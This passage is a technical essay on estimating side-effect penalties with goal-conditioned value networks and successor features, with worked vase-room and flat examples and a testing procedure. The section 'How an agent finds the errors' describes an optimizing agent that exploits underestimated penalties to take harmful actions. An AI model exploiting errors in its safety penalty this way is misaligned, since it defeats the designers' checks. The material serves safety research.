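The penalty formula gives each goal g a weight p(g), which a designer can set freely, but the estimator gives a useful value for a goal only if the goal fits its input format, its features can express the goal's reward, it trained on similar goals, and the goal is near enough that discounting doesn't shrink its value to almost nothing. A goal that fails any of these conditions keeps its weight in the formula, but the estimated loss it contributes is wrong and often close to zero.

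### Turning a goal into an input

Some rewards cannot be described by a goal state or a weight vector. For these, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes methods in which the designer labels a sample of states with their rewards. An encoder network compresses the labelled sample into a vector and passes it to the value network. One such method, functional reward encoding, trains its encoder on a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards produced by random neural networks.

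Compression gives some different goals the same vector, and therefore the same estimated value. Suppose the vector describes only the agent's cell, so that "right middle, vase whole" and "right middle, vase broken" look identical. If both goals appear equally often in training and the network minimizes squared error, it learns the average of their values. At the start these are 0.656 and 0.81, so the estimate is 0.733. Just after the vase breaks they are 0 and 0.9, so the estimate is 0.45. The estimated loss is 0.283 for each goal, although the true value fell by 0.656 for the first goal and rose by 0.09 for the second.

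The truncated difference should ignore the gain and average 0.328 over the two goals. The shared vector has already mixed the gain into the loss, so it causes the cancellation that comparing goal by goal was meant to prevent.

### Goals near the span of the features

Di Ventura and colleagues measured several kinds of error in a four-room gridworld with 104 cells, which is small enough to compute every quantity exactly. For the successor-feature methods, each feature was 1 inside one block of cells and 0 elsewhere. Four-by-four blocks gave nine features, two-by-two blocks gave 36, and single cells gave 104.

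These features can represent a goal only if its reward is the same in every cell of a block. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step in one cell of an open four-by-four block, and the data cover the block evenly. The closest fit gives a reward of 1/16 in every cell of the block. At the experiment's discount of 0.95, staying on the right cell has a value of 20, but the estimate is 1.25, and moving to the far corner of the block doesn't change the estimate. A penalty over such goals measures whether people can still reach each block. That is good enough for goals like "be somewhere in the kitchen", but too coarse if people need to reach a particular light switch.

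Adding features allows more goals but increases other errors. In the four-room test, the misfit between rewards and features vanished once there was one feature per cell, but the learning error of the single-network methods grew with the number of features. For a fixed set of stored policies, the error from lacking a suitable policy grew instead, because the same policies had to cover a larger space of goals. The total error stayed about the same size for all the methods. A designer who doubles the features should therefore expect to need more data or more policies.

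### The data as a hidden goal distribution

Successor features and forward-backward representations both fit a reward r by least squares over the training data:

z = ( E_ρ[ φφᵀ ] )⁻¹ E_ρ[ r φ ]

Here ρ is again the share of the data in each state, so a misfit in a state that makes up 10% of the data counts a hundred times as much as the same misfit in a state that makes up 0.1%.

Suppose one feature covers both a corridor and the cupboard beside it, and the recordings contain 99 steps in the corridor for every step at the cupboard. The closest fit to the reward for standing at the cupboard is 0.01 per step in both places, and the closest fit to the reward for standing in the corridor is 0.99. If a robot blocks off the whole area, the estimated loss is 1% of the true loss for the cupboard goal and 99% for the corridor goal. Even if the designer gave the two goals equal weight, the estimate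 in effect counts the corridor goal 99 times as much as the cupboard goal.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that this bias also affects how well agents act. When only a few states have high rewards, least squares fits the many low-reward states and can rank them above the high-reward ones. Adding features did not solve the problem. With a fixed number of reward samples, a four-legged robot reached its goals in a maze 74.3% of the time with 50 features and 9.2% with 500.

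Their remedy adjusts the least-squares vector until the high-reward states score clearly above the rest, then rescales it to length 1. Success rose to 87.7% with 50 features and 79.6% with 500. The adjustment works on the ranking of states, which suits an agent that only has to act, but a penalty needs the size of each goal's loss, which the rescaling discards.

The data also affect which goals the estimator trains on. Hindsight relabelling takes its goals from visited states, as did the UVFA in the 2020 test of the future-task reward. In the vase room, an agent that picks among its five actions at random spends an average of ten steps with the vase intact, so in 100-step recordings the eight intact-vase goals make up 10% of visited states. They would make up 47% (8/17) if every state counted equally.

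If the designer also draws the penalty's goals from these recordings, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.088 instead of 0.384, even with perfect values. With recordings of 1,000 steps, it falls to 0.009. The more time the explorer spends in a room it has already damaged, the smaller the penalty for damaging it again.

### What reweighting costs

The obvious correction is to restore the intended weights when averaging. Let q(g) be the share of training that goal g received, and e(g) the size of the error in its estimated loss. The truncated and absolute differences never enlarge an error, so the error in the penalty is at most

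Σ p(g) e(g) = Σ q(g) · (p(g)/q(g)) · e(g) ≤ max( p/q ) × Σ q(g) e(g)

The last sum is the average error on the training goals, so reweighting can multiply this error by as much as the largest ratio of a goal's new weight to its training weight.

In the 100-step recordings, the agent stands in the right middle cell with the vase whole for 0.42 steps on average, so this goal gets 0.42% of the training. The designer wants it to have 1/17 of the weight, or 5.9%, which is 14 times as much. Suppose the network is exactly right about every other goal but estimates no loss for this one when the vase breaks. The average training error is then only 0.0027, but after reweighting, the penalty is too small by 0.039, about a tenth of its correct value.

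The bound is reached only when the errors are concentrated on the goals with the largest ratio. The errors are likely to fall roughly this way, since a network usually does worst on the goals it was trained on least. If a goal never appeared in training, its ratio is infinite and reweighting cannot help.

Choosing the training goals before training starts is safer. A designer who can generate goal states can give a goal-conditioned network as many goals with an intact vase as the penalty needs. For a forward-backward representation, the weights come from the recorded states, so the designer has to record different states, for example by starting more episodes with the vase whole.

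### Training goals that resemble the penalty's goals

Successor-feature methods usually draw their training goals as random directions in the space of features. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this wastes most of the training. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the successor features ψ across all policies, the variance of the return ψ · z across policies is zᵀΣz. Each entry of a random unit vector has a mean square of 1/d, and different entries are uncorrelated, so the average variance is

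(sum of the diagonal entries of Σ) / d

If an agent can vary its behaviour along only a few directions, adding features makes the returns of good and bad policies on a typical goal almost equal, and training noise then hides the difference. This depends on the length of the feature vector staying bounded as features are added. If each new feature brings as much variation as the old ones, the total variation grows with the number of features, d, and the difference in returns doesn't fade.

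The same dilution affects a penalty whose goals are random directions in feature space. Under the policy of staying put, breaking the vase changes one successor feature by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. Over random goals of length 1, the absolute change in value averages 6.4 with two features and 0.8 with a hundred, because most goals over a hundred features put little weight on the one that changed.

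Bendib and colleagues instead take their training goals from recorded behaviour. They add up the discounted features over a stretch of a recording and rescale the sum to length 1, which gives the goal of that length on which the stretch scores highest. Training on these goals raised performance on unseen goals by 20% on average across several environments and methods.

A side-effect penalty might benefit too, but the test goals were movements such as running and jumping, which the paper notes are likely to appear in recorded data. Goals that the recorded agent rarely served get even less training than before. The method improves the signal in general, but it increases the reweighting ratio for those goals.

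Di Ventura and colleagues tested what happens when a new goal is far from the training goals. They trained on four goals, repeated this 50 times, and ordered the runs by the distance from the test goal to the nearest training goal. A single network's fit got worse as this distance grew. With stored policies, the successor features are unaffected, but the policies suit the new goal less well, so a distant goal causes errors with either design.

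### Goals near enough in time

A goal N steps away has value γ^N, so discounting shifts the goal distribution's weight toward nearby goals. At 100 steps, the value is about 0.37 with γ = 0.99 and 0.006 with γ = 0.95. An agent with γ = 0.95 could therefore stop people from reaching any goal 100 steps away, and its penalty would hardly change.

We can turn this into a maximum distance. If the typical error of the network is ε, a goal's whole value is smaller than the error beyond

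N = ln ε / ln γ

With ε = 0.05, this is 58 steps at γ = 0.95 and 298 at γ = 0.99. A robot that covers half a metre per step could protect goals within about 29 metres in the first case and 149 metres in the second.

Dividing each value by γ^N to restore the weight of distant goals is another form of reweighting. With N = 100 steps and γ = 0.95, it multiplies the error in the value by 169.

A higher discount factor isn't always better, even if the network can learn with it. If an agent leaves a box in the way and a goal that was 20 steps away is now 25 steps away, the goal's value falls by 0.081 at γ = 0.95 but by 0.040 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ makes the penalty give more weight to the destruction of distant goals and less to everyday inconvenience. The designer has to decide which of these matters more before choosing γ, since the weights p(g) can't be used to make that choice.

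### The best features when the goals are unknown

A designer who has no idea what people will want might still ask which features lose the least. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, worked this out for three families of goals in finite worlds, each defined through the training data:

- Gaussian rewards give every state and action an independent random reward with variance 1/ρ.
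- A random goal state gives a reward of 1/ρ at one state and action, drawn from the data, and zero elsewhere.
- Scattered rewards place a random number of such rewards, with random sizes and signs.

The same features are best for all three families, even though the first gives rewards everywhere and the second rewards only one thing. This is because Ollivier's measure of performance depends only on the average products of rewards at pairs of points. For a point that makes up 20% of the data, the average squared reward under Gaussian rewards is 1/0.2 = 5. Under a random goal, the point gets a reward of 5 one time in five, so the average square is also 25 × 0.2 = 5. Products between different points average zero in both families. Scattered rewards give a multiple of the same averages, plus a term for a constant reward, which never favours one action over another.

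The performance measure relies on strong assumptions. The agent stays close to a reference policy, usually the one that produced the recordings, and receives a penalty T for deviating from it. It uses only the reference policy's successor features. If T is large, the return lost through imperfect features is proportional to the average squared error in the advantages, up to an error that shrinks as 1/T². An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the reference policy's actions in the same state. Ollivier says it is unclear how far the approximation extends in practice.

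The discount factor decides which features win. As γ approaches 1, the best features describe slow variations across the whole world. As γ approaches 0, they describe differences between neighbouring options. What happens in between follows from a short calculation for a deterministic world. Take a reward h(s) whose expected value shrinks by a factor λ at each step under the reference policy:

1. The value of state s is h(s) / (1 − γλ).
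2. The advantage of an action that leads to s′ is γ( h(s′) − λh(s) ) / (1 − γλ).
3. The average of its square, relative to the average square of h, is γ²(1 − λ²) / (1 − γλ)².

Ollivier's best features are those with the highest such ratio. For rewards of this type, the ratio peaks at λ = γ, as the table shows.

| λ | The pattern lasts about | Ratio at γ = 0.9 | Ratio at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
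| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.4 | 49.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.16 | 16.2 |

Suppose a vase breaks, and someone replaces it, about once in a thousand steps. At γ = 0.9, a feature for the vase comes last in this table because very few states have an available action that affects the vase. But a side-effect penalty depends on those states.

Some of the result carries over to a side-effect penalty. Attainable utility preservation compares an action's Q-value with the Q-value of doing nothing in the same state, and the difference between them equals the difference between the two actions' advantages. If the reference policy does nothing with probability p, the mean squared error of this difference is at most 1/p times the mean squared error of the advantages. The factor is 5 if the reference policy picks among five actions at random. A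 designer who has no better information about people's goals and is content with values under the reference policy can therefore use Ollivier's features without choosing among the three families.

Most penalties need more than that. They use the value of the best policy for each goal, and that policy may behave very differently from anything in the recordings. Some also compare states that are many steps apart. The theory also assumes that the reference policy keeps returning to every state. In the vase room, a random explorer eventually breaks the vase permanently, so the long-run share of intact-vase states is zero. Replacing the vase at intervals fixes this, but the length of the intervals determines how much the vase counts.

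Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the best features. The forward-backward and graph Laplacian features that did best in the comparison by Touati and colleagues may be close to optimal, but in general they are not the optimal features.

A designer also can't choose features by their Bellman gap, which is how much the estimates violate the recursion that values obey. Ollivier proves that for random Gaussian or goal-state rewards, the expected squared gap depends only on the number of independent features. In the vase room it would be 85 − 10 = 75 for any ten independent features, whether or not one records the state of the vase.

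### Matching goals to estimators

The table brings these limits together with those of the individual estimators.

| Goals | Estimator | How to compute the average | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short list that the designer can name | Separate learners | Weighted sum over the list | Everything that is not on the list |
| Reaching any of many states | Goal-conditioned network, with a quasimetric design if little is random | Draw goals from p(g) and compare values in the current state and at the baseline | Distant goals and kinds of goal missing from training |
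| Weighted sums of named features | Successor features with several stored policies | Draw weight vectors and use the best stored policy for each; a formula exists for a fixed policy and normally distributed weights | Anything without a feature, and combinations that no stored policy achieves |
| Rewards that vary smoothly across states | Forward-backward representation | Compute z for each reward from stored states and run F for each goal in both states | Short-range detail, rewards in rarely visited states, and rewards that the features turn into zero |
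| Rewards known only from labelled examples | Reward encoder with a value network | Encode each reward, then run the value network in both states | Differences between goals that share a vector |
| Several objects used together | Any shared estimator, with the combination as a feature or a training goal | Give the combinations their own weights | Combinations that the designer did not include |

All of these methods assume that the penalty averages over goals. A designer might instead penalize the largest loss on any goal, to stop an agent from sacrificing one person's goal for many small gains elsewhere. This worst-case rule needs accurate values for every goal. Suppose there are 1,000 goals, and each estimated loss has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors typically average about 0.0016, although truncation keeps some of them from cancelling. The largest error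 is about 0.16, so the worst-case rule would penalize a harmless step by roughly that much.

Real errors aren't independent, but the problem remains. Short feature vectors also can't represent some rewards, as Zheng and colleagues proved, so we can't use them to compute a worst case over all possible rewards. A worst-case rule is practical only for a short list of goals, each with its own well-tested learner.

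### One flat, three kinds of goal

Suppose a robot tidies a flat overnight, and its designer wants to protect what the residents might do the next day. The designer puts half the weight of the goal distribution on reaching the five rooms, 30% on using single objects such as a torch or a radio, and 20% on listening to the radio by torchlight during a power cut.

Based on the table, a goal-conditioned network seems suitable for the rooms. Every room is within 58 steps, so γ = 0.95 is high enough. The designer draws training goals evenly from the rooms, because goals drawn from the recordings would mostly be in the hallway. For the objects, successor features are enough, with one feature for "the torch is on" and another for "the radio is on".

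The two estimators use different scales. The network gives a value of 1 for arriving in a room, while a feature that stays on forever adds up to 20. The designer has to multiply the feature values by 1 − γ, which is 0.05 here, or the objects will count twenty times too much.

The goal that needs both objects is harder, and it can be an exception to Krakovna and colleagues' argument that simple goals are enough. Suppose the torch and the radio each need one battery, the flat has only two, and the robot throws one away. The residents can still reach every room and use either the torch or the radio, but they can no longer use both at once. The correlation between goals that *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* relies on fails here, because neither single-object goal loses any value.

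The designer could leave the joint goal to the two features, plus a constant. Suppose that in the recordings the torch and the radio are each on 10% of the time, independently. The least-squares fit to a reward of 1 per step when both are on is then

0.1 × torch + 0.1 × radio − 0.01

With both on, the fitted reward is 0.19 per step, and with only one on it is 0.09. After rescaling, the estimated loss from throwing away the battery is 0.1, but the true loss is 1. The goal has a weight of 20%, so the penalty is 0.02 instead of 0.2.

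For comparison, suppose the robot leaves a laundry basket in the hallway, which lengthens the trip to the bathroom from 10 steps to 25. The value of reaching the bathroom falls from 0.599 to 0.277, and with a weight of 10% the penalty is 0.032. The robot therefore gets a larger penalty for leaving the basket, which anyone can move, than for making the joint goal impossible.

As in the vase room, a third feature for the combination would correct the estimate if the robot also stores a policy that switches both on. With 20 objects there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the designer would probably include only the combinations that people use.

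The alternative is to train a goal-conditioned network on the combinations as goal states, but accuracy remains a problem. In tests by Tu and colleagues, a forward-backward agent with least squares succeeded 50.4% of the time when a robot arm had to move one cube and 1.9% of the time when it had to move two. The goal-conditioned agent did better on the two-cube task than the agents that had to infer a vector from the reward, although the two approaches performed about equally well on average across all tasks. Separate learners may be worth the training time for the few combinations that matter most, such as a person's medicine and the glass of water they take it with.

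## Checking the penalty for errors

After choosing goals and an estimator, a designer still has to check whether the resulting penalty is right. Even fairly accurate value estimates can give a wrong penalty, because the penalty is a small difference between much larger numbers. In the vase room, the values of reachable goals lie between about 0.65 and 1, while the penalty for an ordinary step on the way round is between 0.03 and 0.08. An error of 0.05 in one of those values is small relative to the value but can be as large as the penalty.

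### The noise floor

Suppose each estimated value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent moves to a new state in which every goal is worth exactly what it was worth at the baseline. The penalty should be zero, but the estimate is not:

1. The true values cancel, so the estimated loss for each goal is one error minus another. Its standard deviation is σ√2.
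2. The truncated difference keeps the positive half. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s, that half contributes s/√(2π) on average.
3. With s = σ√2, the expected penalty is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

With σ = 0.05, this noise floor is 0.028. The floor for the absolute difference is twice as high. A signed average has no noise floor, but gains on some goals can cancel losses on others.

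Averaging over more goals does not remove the floor, because every goal adds a positive amount on average. With 1,000 goals the estimate is 0.028, give or take 0.001, which is precise but wrong. A real loss can easily be smaller than the floor. If an action makes one goal in 200 unreachable, and that goal was worth 0.9, the true penalty rises by 0.9/200 = 0.0045, about a sixth of the floor.

Distant goals make this worse. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) uses a simplified model of the errors to show that the gap in value between progress and failure shrinks with distance from the goal and can become too small to detect.

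### Which errors change the agent's choice

Adding the same constant to both penalties doesn't change how an agent ranks two actions. In the example, the harmless action's penalty is 0.0282 and the harmful one's is 0.0326, so the agent still prefers the harmless one. More goals do help with this comparison. With 200 goals, one of them lost, the random part of the gap between the two penalties has a standard deviation of 0.0031, and the agent ranks the actions wrongly about 8% of the time. With 1,000 goals, five of them lost, the error rate falls to about 0.1%.

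In practice, noise rarely adds the same amount to the penalty for every action. The amount depends on how much the goals' true values change, because noise inflates the truncated difference only when the true difference is close to zero. With σ = 0.05 in the vase room, noise raises the penalty from 0 to 0.028 when nothing has changed, but only from 0.384 to 0.386 for breaking the vase.

The floor also depends on how far the agent has moved. A network tends to make similar errors in similar states, and these partly cancel in the subtraction. If the errors at the two states have a correlation of 0.9, the floor is 0.009 instead of 0.028. An agent that crosses the building therefore gets a larger penalty than one that stays near the baseline state, even if it does no harm.

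Even a constant floor matters if the episode ends when the agent finishes its task, because it penalizes every step. A two-step detour adds 0.056 to the total penalty. If the detour avoids the loss of that one goal in 200, it is worthwhile only if the loss would otherwise have been penalized on at least 13 steps.

Errors that many goals share are worse than independent ones, because sampling more goals does not average them out. In the two-stream design, every value in a state depends on one state vector, so a mistake in that vector can raise all the estimates together. If the network overestimates every value in the damaged state by 0.01, the penalty there falls by about 0.005, which is enough to hide the lost goal.

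Using two separately trained networks can remove the part of the floor that comes from independent errors, but not the part that comes from errors the networks share. One network picks the goals that seem to have lost value, and the other measures how much they lost. When nothing has really changed, the second network's independent errors are unrelated to the first network's choice, so they average to zero.

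A simpler fix is to ignore small losses. If the penalty subtracts 0.14 from each loss before truncating, the floor in the example drops to 0.0006, and the lost goal still adds 0.0038. But the agent can then delay everyone by a few steps without penalty.

### High values for goals that are gone

The most dangerous error is a high value for a goal that the agent has just made unreachable, because the penalty then misses the harm it should catch. If the network undervalues a goal that is still reachable, the penalty is too large and the agent is needlessly careful.

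If the network still gives all eight intact-vase goals a value of 0.7 after the vase breaks, the estimated penalty is 0.058 instead of 0.384. That is less than the 0.062 penalty for stepping into the top left corner, which harms nothing.

Estimates for unreachable goals can be checked against a known value. *SUN* (2026), which proposes a way for exploring agents to choose goals, includes a proof that a goal no policy can reach has a value of exactly zero under every policy. Networks often give such goals a nonzero value, partly because the recursion accumulates errors. In the room with the broken vase, the target for an intact-vase goal is 0.9 times the estimate at the next state, and the value of a state is the highest of its five Q-values. If each Q-value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the five errors averages 0.058. The recursion adds this amount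 again at every step, so the estimate settles at 0.058/(1 − 0.9) = 0.58 or more instead of zero.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also attributes errors that build up over long routes to updates that take a maximum. Its method first learns the values of short stretches of a recording, then combines these into values for longer stretches without maximizing over noisy estimates. This alone gives only the values of the recorded behaviour, so the method also joins stretches from different recordings to approach the optimal values.

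Without noise, a false value fades slowly, because each full round of updates multiplies it by γ. A false value of 0.5 takes 45 rounds to fall to 0.05 at γ = 0.95, and 229 rounds at γ = 0.99. The value fades only if the training includes that goal from that state.

Some networks can't represent the correct value of an unreachable goal. If the agent gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal, that value is minus infinity. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) point out in *Search on the Replay Buffer* that a standard Q-network cannot output this. Their network instead predicts a probability for each possible number of steps, with a last category for "this many or more". When they removed this feature, their agent did worse than a random policy.

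### Training on goals the agent did not reach

Hindsight relabelling makes the problem worse when all its goals come from later in the same episode, because the relabelled transitions have positive rewards by construction, as *GCHR* (2025) notes. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that simply imitate relabelled episodes, because they learn what the agent's actions achieved but ignore the evidence that those actions missed the original goal.

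Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied this in agents that plan by imagining future states and trying to reach them. Some imagined states can never exist, and others are real but can no longer be reached from the agent's current state. In their test world, a grid with lava, the agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. It cannot drop either item, so once it holds the sword, it can no longer reach any state without the sword, just as an agent cannot reach any state with an intact vase after the vase breaks.

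They trained a separate network to estimate how many steps the agent needs to reach a goal. At each update the estimate for a state becomes one more than the estimate for the next state, so for an unreachable goal it keeps growing. This works only if such goals appear in the training, and they added them in two ways:

- Some goals come from the whole store of past experience in the same task. If the agent took the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another, a state from one episode paired with a goal from the other can be an impossible request.
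- Some goals come from the agent's own imagination, so the network also learns about states that cannot exist.

Zhao and colleagues most often used a mixture that took half its goals from the same episode, a quarter from the whole store and a quarter from imagination. On grids of 12 by 12 cells, about 3% of the imagined states were impossible and about 5% were possible but unreachable. They computed the exact distances and found that the new network made much smaller errors on both kinds. The planning agents then chose unreachable goals less often and did better in unfamiliar grids. A third agent, which learns from imagined transitions, also improved when it discarded those to which the network gave less than a 5% chance of being possible in one step.

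Drawing more goals from the whole store reduced errors for states that were real but out of reach, while drawing more from imagination reduced errors for impossible states. The whole store matters more for a side-effect penalty, because the harm to be penalized is that an action puts a state out of reach. An impossible state has a true value of zero before and after any action, so a false estimate for it only adds noise.

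The added goals also leave less training for reachable ones. Imagined goals seemed to make one of the planning agents less accurate on reachable goals, although they greatly improved the other. In the 100-step recordings of the vase room, nine in ten visited states have a broken vase, so drawing goals from the whole store pairs a broken vase with an intact-vase goal 9% of the time. If only a quarter of the goals come from the store, such pairs make up about 2% of the training. A designer who knows which events are irreversible could add these pairs on purpose.

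Contrastive methods have a similar weakness when failure ends the episode. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Arrive and Survive* that these methods overestimate values if they train only on the states reached before a failure. The training treats those states as the agent's whole future, which divides the true value by 1 − γ^L, where L is the number of steps left before failure. At γ = 0.99, the estimate is 1.6 times too high for a robot 100 steps from a fall and more than 10 times too high for a robot 10 steps from one. A penalty based on these values would barely reflect that the agent was about to destroy itself.

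They add a small network that predicts the chance of surviving, trained only on whether each episode ended in failure. They use this prediction to correct the scores of actions, and they give less weight to short, failed episodes in training. The average time at the goal rose in all 12 simulated tasks, including from 276.8 to 684.0 steps out of 1,000 for a four-legged robot and from 22.2 to 266.4 for a humanoid. In a separate test with smaller networks, the survival term alone raised the humanoid's time from 13.8 to 288.7 steps, while the reweighting alone raised it only to 28.3, so missing information about failure seems to have caused most of the poor performance.

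### How an agent finds the errors

The errors discussed so far occur by chance. But an agent that maximizes its reward minus the penalty searches for actions with a low estimated penalty, and the estimate can be low either because the action is harmless or because the network is wrong.

Suppose an agent can do a task in one safe way, with a true penalty of 0.05, or in many harmful ways, each with a true penalty of 0.10. Every estimate has an independent, unbiased error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If there is only one harmful way, its estimated penalty is lower than the safe one's about 4% of the time. With 100 harmful ways, the lowest estimate among them averages 0.05, and the agent picks a harmful one about half the time. With 1,000, it does so about three times in four, only because there are more options. Raising β doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors and the real differences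 equally.

Eysenbach and colleagues saw this happen in route planning. Their agent treats past observations as points on a map, uses a goal-conditioned network to estimate the distances between them, and searches for the shortest route. If the network wrongly puts two distant points close together, the search will use this false shortcut, or "wormhole". Combining several separately trained networks raised the success rate by 10% to 20% for goals at least ten steps away.

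*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the lowest of several networks' estimates as a cautious measure of whether a goal is reachable. A cautious penalty would use the lowest estimate for the current state and the highest for the baseline. With two networks for each and σ = 0.05, this raises the noise floor from 0.028 to 0.061, so the agent is penalized more for harmless steps too. This method also can't correct an error that all the networks share, and they may all misjudge unreachable goals if none of them trained on such goals.

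Continued training can help correct a penalty that is too low, if some training goals are unreachable. An agent that exploits a falsely high value keeps visiting the state where the value is wrong, so the network gets plenty of data there. Training on unreachable goals should then lower the value and raise the penalty. If the goals come only from later in the same episode, the agent can break the vase repeatedly without generating an example where an intact vase is an unreachable goal. Penalties that are too high don't get corrected this way, because the agent avoids those states.

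### A checking procedure

The designer should begin with a world that is small enough to solve exactly and has at least one irreversible event, and compare both the learned values and the loss for each goal with the exact ones. An average error over the training data can be misleading. In the vase room, 72 of the 289 pairs of state and goal combine a broken vase with an intact-vase goal, and training only on later states never includes any of them. A network trained this way could have no training error and still be wrong about a quarter of the table. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by reporting separate errors for reachable, unreachable and impossible goals. Checking the agent's behaviour is a cruder test, but it revealed a problem in the 2020 gridworlds, where the agent caused side effects with the network's values but not with exact values.

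The next check also works in worlds too large to solve. The designer does something that is certainly permanent, such as smashing a vase or pushing a box into a corner, and checks the values of all the goals this makes impossible. Each value should be zero. With σ = 0.05, a value above 0.15 is unlikely to be noise. The designer also makes a change that is easy to undo, such as moving a chair, which should get a small penalty. If the smashed vase and the moved chair get similar penalties, the network is probably estimating values as if the vase could be restored.

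Some harms take time to appear, so the designer should keep monitoring the agent after it reaches its goal. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the uncorrected robots reached the goal in a respectable share of episodes, but they often then fell or hit something. These failures were visible only in the time the robots spent at the goal.

The penalty then needs testing on goals the network did not train on. Leaving out single goals at random is too easy a test, because the network can interpolate between their neighbours. A harder test leaves out a whole kind of goal, such as every goal in one room or every goal involving a radio, and then damages something that only those goals need. The penalty fails this test if it barely changes. When Schaul and colleagues trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in a fourth, policy quality was only 24%.

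Eysenbach and colleagues trained a network to estimate distances to goals in 100 simulated houses and tested it in 22 others. An agent that used the network directly reached fewer than 20% of goals ten steps away. When a search combined the network's short-distance estimates into longer routes, the agent reached almost 80%. This suggests that estimates for nearby goals carry over to new places better than estimates for distant ones, so the designer should report errors by distance.

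The designer then varies the number of features and the number of sampled goals, repeating the probes for each setting. If a smashed vase gets no penalty with 50 features but a large one with 100, the 50-feature vectors were representing the relevant goals as zero. If the penalty keeps changing at every size, none of the settings can be trusted yet.

The penalty should settle as the number of sampled goals grows. If an occasional sample gives a much larger penalty than the rest, most samples are probably too small to include the goals that the action harms. The settled penalty includes the noise floor. The designer can estimate this floor by training two networks from different random starting points, evaluating the same state with both for all the goals, and averaging the truncated difference between them. Since the state is the same, any difference is noise. This estimate will usually be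 too high, because the penalty compares two similar states using one network, whose errors in the two states partly cancel.

The fifth check is whether harmful actions rank above harmless ones. The designer collects pairs of actions that do the same job, one with a side effect and one without, and counts how often the harmful one gets the larger penalty. A rate of one half is no better than guessing. Eysenbach and colleagues used a similar measure, the area under a precision-recall curve, to test whether predicted distances matched the goals their agent could reach. This measure depends only on the order of the predictions, so a floor that is the same everywhere doesn't affect it. Their distances scored 22% higher than those of an earlier method, although the two methods' policies were about equally good at reaching nearby goals.

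The pairs should include small harms, because a network can rank a smashed vase correctly and still miss the loss of one goal in 200. They should also include harmless detours. If the features encode only position, the penalty fails this check in the vase room even though every value is exact. A correct ranking doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough to outweigh the task reward, so the designer still has to test that by running the agent.

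The last check comes after the agent has trained against the penalty, because training may have led it to states where the estimate is wrong. The designer records the states the agent now visits and repeats the earlier comparisons there. In a small world, the estimated penalty should be about as accurate along the agent's route as along a random one. If it is accurate on random routes but too low on the agent's, training has led the agent to an error in the estimate. The designer can then add those states to the training data, paired with goals that can't be reached from them, and retrain both the network and the agent.

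One trained agent is not enough for this check. If about one agent in eight breaks the vase every time, as the 2020 results suggest, a single agent will usually show no failures. At a failure rate of 12%, it takes 24 separately trained agents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that fails.
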